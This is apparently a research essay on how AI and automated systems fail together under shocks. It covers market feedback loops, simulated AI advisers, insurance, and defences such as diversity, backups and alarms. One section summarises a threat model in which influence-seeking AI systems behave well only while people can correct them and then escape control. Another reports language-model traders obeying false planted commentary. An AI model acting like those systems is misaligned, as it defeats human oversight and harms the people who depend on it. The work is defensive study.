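Repair was fastest where the outcome was known soon after the prediction. A French electricity forecaster learns the actual demand for 48 half-hours every day, and the adaptive model was close to its normal accuracy by the second month. A VaR model can be checked against only one result a day. Still, a correct model would have three breaches in ten trading days only about once in 9,000 such periods, so a bank can recognise the failure within two weeks. Some banks then take a week or more to load new market data, and Abboud and colleagues suggest this delay may have added to their breaches.

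Lenders using loan models like Fritsch and Prescott's find out much later whether the predictions were right. When several lenders have to wait for the same defaults, their models will stay wrong for the same months, however quickly each team works.

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within four weeks, which removed the burden on nurses but did not fix the underlying problem. At the 24 hospitals in the study, the model still produced more alerts in the fifth week after the first COVID-19 case than in the third. Many hospitals had also designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so correcting the scores alone might not have been enough.

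Teams forecasting COVID-19 cases found no lasting fix for their models. They could learn from the data on each wave, yet most missed the next one in the same direction. The CDC published their combined forecast for 16 months before giving up on it.

### Whether people did better

People corrected several of these models during the crisis. Experts had to adjust the French electricity forecasts in the first weeks of lockdown. Obst and colleagues give no error for the adjusted forecasts, so it isn't clear how much the experts helped. Hand-chosen weights may have helped LNQ-ens1, but Lopez and colleagues could not separate the effect of the weights from that of its models and data.

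A scenario designed by people also understated parts of the 2020 market shock. On 6 February 2020, the Federal Reserve published the "severely adverse" scenario for that year's bank stress tests, which was meant to be worse than any likely downturn. In it, the VIX peaked at 70, share prices fell by 26 per cent and the ten-year government bond yield fell by 0.6 percentage points. Within two months, the VIX had reached 82.7, share prices had fallen by 34 per cent and the yield had dropped by more than 1.3 points. Some other measures, such as the cost of insuring corporate bonds against default, rose less than in the scenario.

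These examples suggest that people helped more by noticing and correcting errors than by predicting the crisis. A forecaster who sees empty streets can lower the estimate by hand, even without knowing exactly how far to lower it.

### Older methods and current systems

Most of the well-measured failures involved conventional statistics. Historical simulation barely learns anything, yet it failed at many banks at once, so machine learning is not the root of the problem. In both the value-at-risk (VaR) tests and the French electricity forecasts, how quickly a model took in new data mattered at least as much as its type.

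Unlike these systems, current language models can read about a lockdown on the day a government announces it. In the electricity studies, however, the dates alone were not enough to correct the year-ahead forecasts, whereas data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, made the first two days' forecasts much better. A language model with access to the Italian data could in principle have made the same adjustment. But if several competing systems had made it, they could all have gone wrong together when Italy recovered faster than France.

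The failure rates of 2020 may also be a poor guide to how much harm such failures would do now. Nurses, grid experts and traders decided whether to act on the output of many of the older models, and they had time to notice errors. An AI agent that buys electricity or places trades by itself would act on its forecasts from the first day of a shock, when almost every model in the French comparison was wrong in the same direction.

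## How joint failures can grow into a catastrophe

A wrong forecast does little harm until someone acts on it. When AI systems act on their own outputs, they can change the prices, stocks or queues that other systems observe, and those systems may then act in the same way. This feedback can make a joint failure much larger than the shock that started it. The best evidence comes from financial markets, where trading programs have reacted to each other's trades for decades.

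### How actions feed back

In a hypothetical market, many programs protect their clients by selling shares whenever prices fall. Bad news lowers prices by 1 per cent. Every program detects the same fall and sells, which lowers prices by another 0.5 per cent. The programs then sell again, which lowers prices by a further 0.25 per cent. Each fall continues to be half the size of the one before, and together they add up to 2 per cent, twice the original shock.

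Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a study of AI wealth advisers, gives the general formula:

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the loop gain, the size of each new fall relative to the one before. A gain of 0.5 doubles the first fall, a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. At 1 or above, the falls never die out. The gain is itself a product:

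κ = π × ε × α × λ / D

The programs manage a share α of the market, and a fraction π of that money follows the selling rule. The term ε is how much they sell for a given fall in price, and λ/D is how far a given sale moves the price.

This formula does not depend on whether the programs' forecasts are right or on who built them. Ten programs from ten companies, even when trained on different data, create the same loop as ten copies of one program if their selling rules are equally strong.

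Reacting together can also make a fall smaller. If the programs buy when prices fall, the gain is negative, and with κ = −0.5 a first fall of 1 per cent shrinks to about 0.67 per cent. Real markets also limit spirals somewhat, because selling four times as much typically lowers the price only about twice as far. But the same sale moves prices further when the market is already volatile.

Similar loops could arise outside finance. If a port closes, every supermarket's ordering program might order extra stock. The orders would empty the warehouses, and the programs would then detect a worse shortage and order even more.

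### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. They used computer models to choose shares, and they bet as much on some shares falling (short selling) as they invested in others. This made them market-neutral, meaning that a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them.

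Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. In 2006 its daily returns typically varied by about 0.5 per cent. It lost 1.16 per cent on 7 August 2007, 2.83 per cent on 8 August and 2.86 per cent on 9 August. On 10 August it gained 5.92 per cent, so it ended the week down 0.43 per cent.

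Khandani and Lo propose that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. The other funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

Borrowing made the loop stronger. A fund might use $25 million of its own capital to support $100 million of shares bought and $100 million sold short. A 2.86 per cent loss then costs it $2.86 million, or more than 11 per cent of its capital. To restore the old ratio of positions to capital, it has to close about 11 per cent of its positions, and its lenders may demand that it do so immediately.

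A follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008), uses records of individual trades to reconstruct the timing of the selling. Some funds had probably been selling gradually since July. The first sharp wave of selling began at 10:45 am on 1 August and lasted 45 minutes. A second lasted from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1 pm. On 8 August, firms that normally profit by buying what others are rushing to sell appear to have pulled back, and losses then spread to every group of shares in the study. By the close on 13 August, five model portfolios were within 2 per cent of their value on the morning of 8 August.

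The funds had searched the same price history for profitable patterns without copying each other, and many used the same commercial risk models. Khandani and Lo also ran their strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia's default led to forced selling in bond markets, and found no sign of stress. They suggest that the growth of such funds had since linked markets that used to be separate.

It is unclear whether the funds' models were wrong. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even numbers. If one fund closes its positions quickly, the rest lose money, even though the identification numbers have no bearing on returns. The rapid rebound in 2007 suggests that the relationships the real funds relied on still held. Their risk models did not account for the funds' own selling, which could cause the price swings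 the models were meant to measure.

Cutting risk was sensible for each fund alone, but so many funds did it at once that Khandani and Lo call it "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". A fund that had sold by 9 August also missed part of the rebound on 10 August.

The loop stopped within days because the forced selling ended and possibly because new investors bought at the low prices. The shares traded on public exchanges, so anyone could see those prices. Khandani and Lo suspect that losses in privately traded contracts would have been larger and slower to reverse. Their evidence is all indirect because they had no access to the funds' records, and they describe their conclusions as tentative.

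### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli's simulation, published in October 2026, applies the same concern to AI systems that manage ordinary investors' savings. The market has 20 large US shares, with returns drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each client has an AI adviser that forms views on the shares, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half the clients have a rule that reduces their holdings when recent price swings become too large. For 30 per cent, a second rule halves their holdings after a loss of 15 per cent.

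However many clients there are, the advisers' views are worth those of only about 2.0 independent decision-makers. The calculation uses the effective number from the earlier section on shared errors, whose limit for a large group is 1/ρ. Kohli derives the correlation from three assumptions:

ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Kohli sets h, the personalised part of each view, at 0.4. The overlap between models from different providers, c, is set at 0.48. H, the chance that two clients use the same provider, is 0.66 if advisers are as concentrated as consumer chatbots, where one provider has about 80 per cent of use. These values give a correlation of 0.49, so the effective number of independent views is 1/0.49, or about 2.0. Even if use were split evenly among countless providers, that number would rise only to 3.5.

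Such uniform views did not cause market-wide selling in the simulation. Kohli measured tail selling, the five-day fall caused by the advisers' own trades that only one period in a hundred exceeds. With AI advisers managing 5 per cent of the market, that fall was 1.41 per cent. The table shows how several changes affected it.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% |
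| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the advisers' daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

In Kohli's simulation, the damage comes from synchronised automation rather than the concentration of models. Changing providers has no detectable effect. An adviser that starts to prefer one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared views crowd clients into the same shares but hardly move the market as a whole. Risk rules, by contrast, trigger sales of everything at once.

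A provider's size matters when it fails alone. Kohli fed the advisers false bad news for five days. When the news reached only one provider, the market fell by 1.05 per cent if that provider had 80 per cent of clients and by 0.19 per cent if it had 10 per cent. When the news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

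In Kohli's 240 varied simulated economies, most of the harm came from many advisers selling on the same signal. Later rounds of the spiral added only a small amount. Kohli's index for predicting tail selling worked just as well when it left out the loop gain, which measures the strength of the feedback. A market can therefore suffer badly from joint action even if the feedback is weak.

AI advisers affected the market mainly in fast crashes. They barely changed ordinary volatility, so it offered almost no warning of this effect. Volatility was 19.5 per cent a year without them and 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market. Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10 per cent of the market. In the 2020 replay, they deepened a fall of about 40 per cent by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the market's lowest point slightly higher because they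 sold early and bought back as the market calmed.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that many clients have similar risk rules that all respond to the same measure of volatility. Kohli shows how much synchronised rules could matter, but not how common they are. AI advisers do not yet trade enough to provide real data, and the simulated ones follow fixed formulas. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who might anticipate the selling and either buy against it or sell first.

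*AI Financial Advice*, a 2026 study of the advice language models give to households, finds that the models mostly let a portfolio drift with the market, with roughly twice the inertia of real households. If AI advisers in actual use behaved this way, tail selling could be smaller than in Kohli's simulation. But a separate risk rule that runs every day would still trigger sales, even if the advice were to hold.

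### Language models as traders

Lo returned to the subject in September 2026 with a team that put real language models into a simulated market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), they first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more alike among more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. However many models were averaged, about half the variance of a single model would have remained. The 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, though, so the link with capability is less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

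The market had one invented share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The models' agreement was useful because they had good information.

Then the researchers gave every model the same false commentary, which said that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. All three had always traded in the right direction when the commentary was neutral.

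The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they followed bad instructions. A model that distrusted such text would do better, and newer models may distrust it. The two studies make different assumptions about almost everything else.

| | Kohli | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who trades | Programs with fixed rules, whose views are correlated like those of real models | Real language models and random traders |
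| What they trade | 20 shares with realistic returns | One share with a known true value |
| Automatic risk rules | Yes, for many clients | None, apart from limits on cash and holdings |
| What causes the worst outcome | Many risk rules selling at once | All models reading the same false commentary |
| Mix of models in the market | Several providers | One kind of model at a time |

Kohli took the correlation figure of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies' agreement on correlation is not independent support. Ross and colleagues also did not test whether a market with several kinds of model would resist the false commentary better. Still, both studies suggest that buying from more providers offers little protection when every system receives the same signal and reacts in the same way.

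Errors in different directions would weaken the loop, because some systems would buy while others sold. But early evidence from live trading suggests that errors may lean the same way. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) finds that independent trading signals from language models share a tendency to be too optimistic. It also cites research on real markets, where trading in hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Even systems with different forecasts can make the same trade if they follow a common rule. In Kohli's simulation, an optimistic adviser and a pessimistic one both sell if volatility rises far enough.

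### Catastrophe without influence-seeking

Societies recover from market crashes, but *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019), an essay on how AI could lead to disaster, describes a failure they could not recover from. In this scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, because being useful is a good way to gain it. These systems behave well as long as people can correct them. People fix the occasional small failure and rely more and more on automation. Eventually, people could no longer recover if many systems failed together, so the systems have less reason to behave well.

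Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or a similar emergency. A few automated systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems further from the conditions they were trained for, so they fail too. Frightened people also start making mistakes, and the incentives that normally keep institutions working break down. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, and adds that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be right.

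Much of this chain would still work if the systems made only unintentional mistakes. A model that misinterprets unfamiliar conditions can enlarge a disturbance whether or not it has goals. The funds of August 2007 enlarged one while trying to protect themselves. Christiano also notes that other things besides machine learning break in unfamiliar conditions.

A permanent catastrophe is harder to explain without influence-seeking. For Christiano, the key difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful systems remain afterwards and people probably can't get rid of them. A faulty credit model doesn't resist removal. Systems that seek influence might also wait to act until people can't recover, whereas systems that are merely mistaken would often fail when people can still cope, and some would do the right thing by luck.

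Honest mistakes should also give more warning. A model that relies on an outdated relation will probably fail in a mild crisis before it fails in a severe one, whereas a system that hides its aims might not. But Christiano points out that fixing small failures promptly could prevent any medium-sized ones. People could then keep growing more dependent on AI systems without testing whether they could manage on their own.

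If the failed systems don't seek influence, a joint failure could therefore be catastrophic only if they do enough harm before people regain control, or if people have nothing to replace them with.

### What a catastrophe would need

For honest mistakes to cause a catastrophe, four conditions would probably have to hold together:

- AI systems run services that people cannot do without for long, such as electricity, food deliveries, payments or hospital care.
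- The failure does harm faster than people can find and repair it.
- No fallback works, because staff are too few or out of practice, or because the same shock disables the backup.
- The failure spreads across sectors, so that none is left in a position to help the others.

The events of August 2007 met only the second condition, and only for a few days. The funds' losses were severe, but nobody depended on them for food or electricity, and outside investors could still buy what the funds were forced to sell.

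Uneven adoption makes the first condition harder to meet. A hospital that works without AI can take patients from one whose systems have failed. People may also use AI for advice without letting it run anything. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22 per cent used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. But low adoption may protect less than expected. In Kohli's simulation, AI advisers with 1 per cent of the market still produced 44 per cent as much tail selling as they did with 5 per cent.

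Harm outpaces repair when a society's reserves run out before services are restored. If shops hold food for three days and staff can restore deliveries by hand in two, customers may never notice that an AI ordering system failed. If restoring deliveries takes ten days, the shops are empty for a week, even though the error was unintentional and everyone knew about it from the first morning. Retraining a model usually takes even longer.

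Switching a system off is quicker, but it removes the service along with the error. It can also cause harm if many operators do it at once. When trading firms pulled back on 8 August 2007, each was in effect switching off to limit its losses, and Khandani and Lo believe this contributed to the worst of the fall. If every electricity supplier stopped its automated buying in the same hour, the grid could be worse off than if they had all continued with poor forecasts.

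People are the usual fallback, but they misjudge new crises too. In 1987, decades before AI advisers, investors had $60 to 90 billion in portfolios that followed a formula for selling as prices fell. So AI has to be compared with what people would have done in the same crisis, and the main difference may be timing. Kohli ran a version of the simulation using an older kind of automated adviser, with the same views, that checked each client only once a month, on staggered dates. Tail selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the new advisers as with the older ones. People who react on different days may be just as wrong, but their selling is not all concentrated in the same week.

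Whether people can take over from failed AI systems also depends on the kind of shock. Experienced staff may be available after a cyberattack, but in a severe pandemic many would be ill just when the models failed. Available staff may also lack the skills, since people who have supervised an automated system for ten years may never have done the work themselves.

Failures can spread between sectors without any AI. On 5 March 2026, during the US–Iran war, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, this made passage too great a financial risk for shipowners even if they could find willing crews. Iran's missiles and mines were the main obstacle, but the insurers' reasonable decision added another. Automated systems could make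 more such decisions, and faster, in sectors whose managers never talk to each other.

There is less evidence about this kind of spread between AI systems. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results apply outside markets. They sketch one possible loop in medical billing, where hospitals' AI systems describe treatments in ways that bring higher payments and insurers' AI systems respond by rejecting more claims. They did not simulate this loop, and the hospitals and insurers in it belong to the same industry.

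As with the failures of separate systems, multiplying the chances of the four conditions would understate the risk. If each held in 10 per cent of shocks and they were independent, all four would coincide in one shock in 10,000. But a society that relies heavily on AI for essential services is also likely to have fewer trained staff and more links between sectors. Suppose one shock in ten strikes such a society, where each condition holds 70 per cent of the time, and that elsewhere each holds about 3 per cent of the time. Each condition still holds in 10 per cent of shocks on average, but all four coincide in about one shock in 40. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

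### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurers rely on most clients not claiming at once, so they have to judge how often AI losses will occur together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million. If a single failure causes all the claims, the average is the same, but each year the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion.

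Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* that the insurance industry could handle one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. CSIS similarly concludes that one model failure could cause thousands of losses among clients with nothing else in common, which would resemble terrorism or a pandemic more than ordinary accidents.

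Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI losses. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of those requests by April. Chubb, a large insurer, warns in a guide for risk managers that AI losses may become more correlated because incidents develop quickly, errors repeat across many transactions and companies depend on the same vendors. Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

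Most of these warnings concern a shared provider. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) also describes the danger of a failure at a major technology company. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) comes closer to the problem of separately built systems. It reports research by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warning that AI losses can spread even among clients with different providers.

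The exclusions do not mean that insurers expect a catastrophe. Insurers are also responding to everyday lawsuits, such as Wolf River Electric's claim for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements about the company in Google's AI-generated summaries. CSIS cites figures showing that US lawsuits over generative AI rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. An insurer may also refuse a risk because it can't price it. According to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their clients use or what they use them for, so they can't tell how many clients one failure would affect.

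Allianz Commercial warns that confirmed AI claims understate the full exposure because other AI losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

If insurance exclusions become standard, a joint failure could do more financial damage. Companies would have to cover their own losses while their customers and suppliers were doing the same. Specialist AI policies exist, but CSIS puts their upper limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. A hospital group or food distributor with larger losses might run out of money before it could restore its services by hand.

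## Ways to keep systems from failing together

Operators of AI systems can't prevent a pandemic or a war, but such a shock does serious harm only if many systems share a weakness and people can't correct or replace them in time. Both conditions depend on choices made beforehand. Most practical experience with such choices comes from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long paid for backups that may never be used.

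### Forced diversity of method and data

Forced diversity means requiring builders to use different methods, data or designs, instead of leaving the choice to each team. This makes it less likely that one shock will expose the same weakness in every model.

A buyer rarely knows which method will cope best with the next shock, and that is a reason to mix them. In Littlewood and Miller's notation, two separately built systems of type A both fail on a particular input with probability θA², two of type B with probability θB², and a mixed pair with probability θAθB. Whatever the values,

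(θA² + θB²)/2 − θAθB = (θA − θB)²/2 ≥ 0

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often, on average, than a pair built by one method picked at random. Suppose one method will fail on 90 per cent of cases in the next shock and the other on 10 per cent. A single-method pair fails together on 81 per cent of cases if the buyer picks the worse method and 1 per cent if the buyer picks the better one, an average of 41 per cent. The mixed pair fails together on 9 per cent. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) shows that forcing diversity limits the worst case when developers can't predict how reliable each method will be.

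The size of the benefit is much less certain. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairs with one program from each university failed 64 times less often than the average single program, but 30 times more often than independent programs would have. Popov and colleagues warn that no theory justifies expecting either ratio in another project.

Each extra version needs its own coding and upkeep, although testing versions against each other reduces the work of checking them. AI agents have made coding cheaper, but varied data remain scarce. A lender can train a model on data from a foreign recession, but no data exist for a kind of crisis that has never happened. Data from another country can also mislead, as French forecasters found when Italy's electricity demand recovered faster than France's.

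### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes computers that work in self-checking pairs. One computer monitors the other, and if they disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over.

Boeing originally planned to write the 777's main flight-control program in three programming languages. According to a University of Bielefeld account, it switched to a single program compiled for three different microprocessors, even though this raised its short-term costs. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing switched because diverse software would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

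Boeing had good reason for this concern. Bishop reports that in a German experiment with reactor software, specification faults made up only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Voting between programs written by separate teams can't correct an error in the specification they all follow. Similarly, ten lenders could use ten different methods to predict defaults and all overlook a payment holiday. A lender might hear about the holiday sooner if its model builders talk to its debt collectors.

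The record doesn't show which company chose better. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure traced to software design faults in a system with diverse software, but they considered this only weak evidence that diversity helps. Airbus's certification did not rely on diversity.

### When the second system is less accurate

A system chosen for being different will often be less accurate in normal times. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, the first system is wrong on 1.5 per cent of cases in normal times and 30 per cent during a shock, while the steady alternative is wrong on 5 per cent in both. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, and staff review every case on which the two systems disagree. The table gives results per 1,000 cases.

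| Second system | Reviews, normal day | Reviews, shock day | Errors nobody catches, normal day | Errors nobody catches, shock day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the first | 25 | 308 | 2.6 | 150 |
| Steady | 63 | 324 | 0.7 | 15 |

The steady system requires 38 more reviews on a normal day, mostly of cases that the first system got right. If shocks make up 1 per cent of days and staff always settle disagreements correctly, the steady system is worth having when catching one more error is worth more than about 12 reviews. A buyer who ignored shocks would put that threshold at about 21. The objection is therefore sound for film recommendations but weak for sepsis, where an uncaught error does much more harm.

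Including an inaccurate model can also do almost no harm. Adding the Saturday model to the French forecasters' weighted mix did not raise the mix's error in normal months, because nobody had to rely on that model alone.

### Functional diversity

Functional diversity means backing up a system with one that works on a different principle and from different inputs. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate altitude in physically different ways. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, each with its own shutdown mechanism, and either can shut down the reactor alone. A sepsis program might be backed up by a nurse who examines the patient. A lender could cap the size of each loan, which limits losses even if every prediction is wrong.

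Backup equipment or staff can give more protection than a second model because they need not rely on the relationship that the shock breaks. The main drawbacks are the added expense and the practice they need.

A backup can be useless if it is identical to the main system. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp describe how the Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with the same hardware and software. A number grew too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut itself down, as its designers had intended. The backup had shut down just before for the same reason, and the launch failed.

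Testing can't easily show that a backup will work in a crisis. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need to see a system handle about 4,600 demands without failure to be 99 per cent confident that it fails on at most one in 1,000. Shocks such as pandemics are too rare to provide that many tests. The system's owner has to use simulations, which may leave out whatever makes the next shock unusual, or argue from the differences between the designs of the main system and the backup.

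### The backup that US reactors need

The NRC has had a policy on common-cause failures in digital control systems since 1993, and it expanded that policy in May 2023, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control* page. The current text is the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*. An applicant must analyse each common-cause failure that could plausibly affect the new system. It must then show that it can prevent the failure or limit the effects, or that the failure adds little risk. If the risk is significant and other measures are inadequate, the plant must have a diverse backup, under these conditions:

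- The backup may do the same job as the failed system or a different one that deals with the problem.
- The applicant must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable both.
- It may be automatic or manual, as long as it acts in time.
- It need not be safety-grade equipment if it is good enough to work reliably in the conditions of the event.

The control room must also have separate displays and controls that let operators start critical safety functions by hand, unless the applicant proposes another approach and the plant is comparably safe.

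The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for its reviewers, adds practical tests. If a system relies on internal diversity as its defence, the diverse parts must not share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them all. Manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect. The applicant must also show that operators can reliably carry out the manual action in the time available.

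Hospitals could apply similar tests. Clinicians would need to be able to see a patient's measurements without using the sepsis program, and to practise recognising sepsis without its alerts. A second program would fail the test if it received its updates through the same faulty tool.

Requiring a diverse backup can make reactors harder to upgrade. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, describe software common-cause failure as an obstacle to digital upgrades that would greatly benefit existing reactors. The NRC has been loosening its rules partly for this reason. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a 2022 proposal by its executive director for operations, Dorman, would let plants omit a diverse automatic backup if a risk analysis supported it.

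In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published draft guidance that removes wording which seemed to stop plants from upgrading reactor protection systems without its prior approval (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026). The effect of these changes on safety is hard to judge. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) notes that limited operating experience makes the reliability of these digital systems difficult to quantify.

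### Separate sources of live evidence

If each system reads its own sources, one frozen price feed or corrupted record can't mislead them all. This requires a second subscription or sensor network, plus checks that the two feeds don't come from the same database. The evidence that separate sources help AI systems is mixed. In Zinner's experiments, varying the sources reduced shared failures less than replacing one of the models did.

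Even small differences between inputs can protect against some faults. Littlewood and colleagues describe Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. They survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many faults appeared only in a very specific state that the second copy didn't share. In another experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs that had caused failures and reran the program. It failed again between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault.

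Shocks will often be near the upper end of that range. If a payment holiday changes what unemployment means for every borrower, a slight change to one borrower's recorded income won't produce the right answer.

### Why agreement is weak reassurance

Two similar systems from the earlier example agree on 98 per cent of normal cases, and about one agreed answer in 375 is wrong. During the shock, they still agree on 69 per cent of cases, but more than one agreed answer in five is wrong. An operator who learned to trust agreement in quiet years could not tell from the answers that it had become less reliable. If one of them is paired with the steady system instead, about one agreed answer in 45 is wrong during the shock.

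*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several AI reviewers vote on a request to give a software account more power over live systems. Every reviewer gets the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs its vote. They approve the request even though it breaches a security boundary. Their agreement proves that the vote was valid, but not that the action was safe.

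Requiring more votes helps only up to a point. Suppose that up to e of n reviewers could endorse the same bad action, and up to u could fail to support a good one. If no reviewer is malicious, the number of approvals required, k, must satisfy

e < k ≤ n − u

Suppose that up to three of seven reviewers might approve a bad action (e = 3) and up to two might fail to approve a good one (u = 2). Requiring four or five approvals then works. If a crisis raises e to 4 and u to 3, no requirement works, because blocking bad actions would take at least five approvals and a good action might get only four. He and Yu propose measuring both e and u instead of assuming that different suppliers or prompts make reviewers independent.

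### A safe default when systems disagree

Disagreement between systems is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one is wrong. Designers can use this by choosing in advance a safe action to take whenever the systems disagree. Bishop compares two designs. One runs two programs and shuts down if they disagree, while the other runs three and follows the majority. Suppose each program has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and all faulty programs fail in the same way. The first design is unsafe only if both programs are faulty, a probability of 1 per cent, while the second is unsafe if at least two are faulty, a probability of 2.8 per cent.

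The pair is safer but is interrupted more often. In 18 per cent of pairs exactly one program is faulty, and the pair shuts down whenever that fault shows. With three programs, the other two could usually outvote the faulty one.

Shutting down is safe for a reactor, but it led to the loss of Ariane 5. Hospitals and power grids can't simply stop either, so their default has to keep a basic service running. The default should also work when every organisation uses it at once, because a shock may make all their systems disagree in the same hour. An electricity supplier, for example, might repeat yesterday's purchases, with corrections made by hand.

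The default should also be obvious to staff. The NRC warns that if an emergency cooling system starts only partly but the display shows a successful start, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if the system had not started at all.

### Alarms for changed conditions

An alarm shortens the time a faulty system does harm. One common kind compares incoming data with the training data, so it would react to patients with unfamiliar symptoms but not to a payment holiday, because the borrowers' data would look the same as before.

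Another kind of monitoring compares predictions with outcomes and needs almost no training. One example is counting how often a bank's losses exceed its value-at-risk estimate. The warning comes only after the losses, which would be far too late for two-year loan forecasts. Lenders could watch for missed first payments instead, but they would get more false alarms.

A builder may also train a second model as an alarm, to predict when the main system will be wrong. If both are trained on the same history, the alarm learns to detect only the main system's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the main system fails in 60 per cent of shocks and the alarm misses 5 per cent of failures in tests. Multiplying these gives a 3 per cent chance of an undetected failure in a shock. But if the alarm misses 80 per cent of the failures that a shock causes, the true figure is 48 per cent. For Littlewood and colleagues,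 the main question about any protective software is how likely it is to fail at the same time as the system it protects.

A cruder alarm can therefore be better. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the control system's software and can put equipment into a safe state by itself. In Michigan, nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts served a similar purpose.

### Slower and smaller automatic responses

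Limits on automatic actions weaken the feedback between systems without making any forecast more accurate. In the simple market described earlier, a limit that halves every program's response would lower the loop gain from 0.8 to 0.4, so the initial price fall would grow to about 1.7 times its size instead of five times. The evidence for AI comes mainly from Kohli's simulation, where varied risk rules, a trading limit and slower trades together cut tail selling by 63 per cent.

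Limiting how fast systems can act disadvantages whoever has to wait. A fund that sells over five days may get a worse price than one that sells at once, so few funds would accept a delay unless their competitors did too. A limit can also block an urgent action, such as replacing the output of a power station that has just failed.

### Enough people to take over

Many of these defences ultimately hand work to people. In the earlier table, the steady pair produced 63 cases to review on a normal day and 324 on a shock day, so a review team sized for normal days would be far too small during a shock.

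The same problem arises between organisations. Suppose ten of them share reserve staff who can cover two failed AI systems at once. If each system fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that no more than two fail is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.93

If a shock raises the probability to 0.6, the reserve is enough only about 1 per cent of the time, and on average four organisations get no help. The table shows how often reserves of different sizes are enough.

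| Failures the reserve can cover | Each fails with probability 0.1 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 38% | 1% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 85% | 17% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

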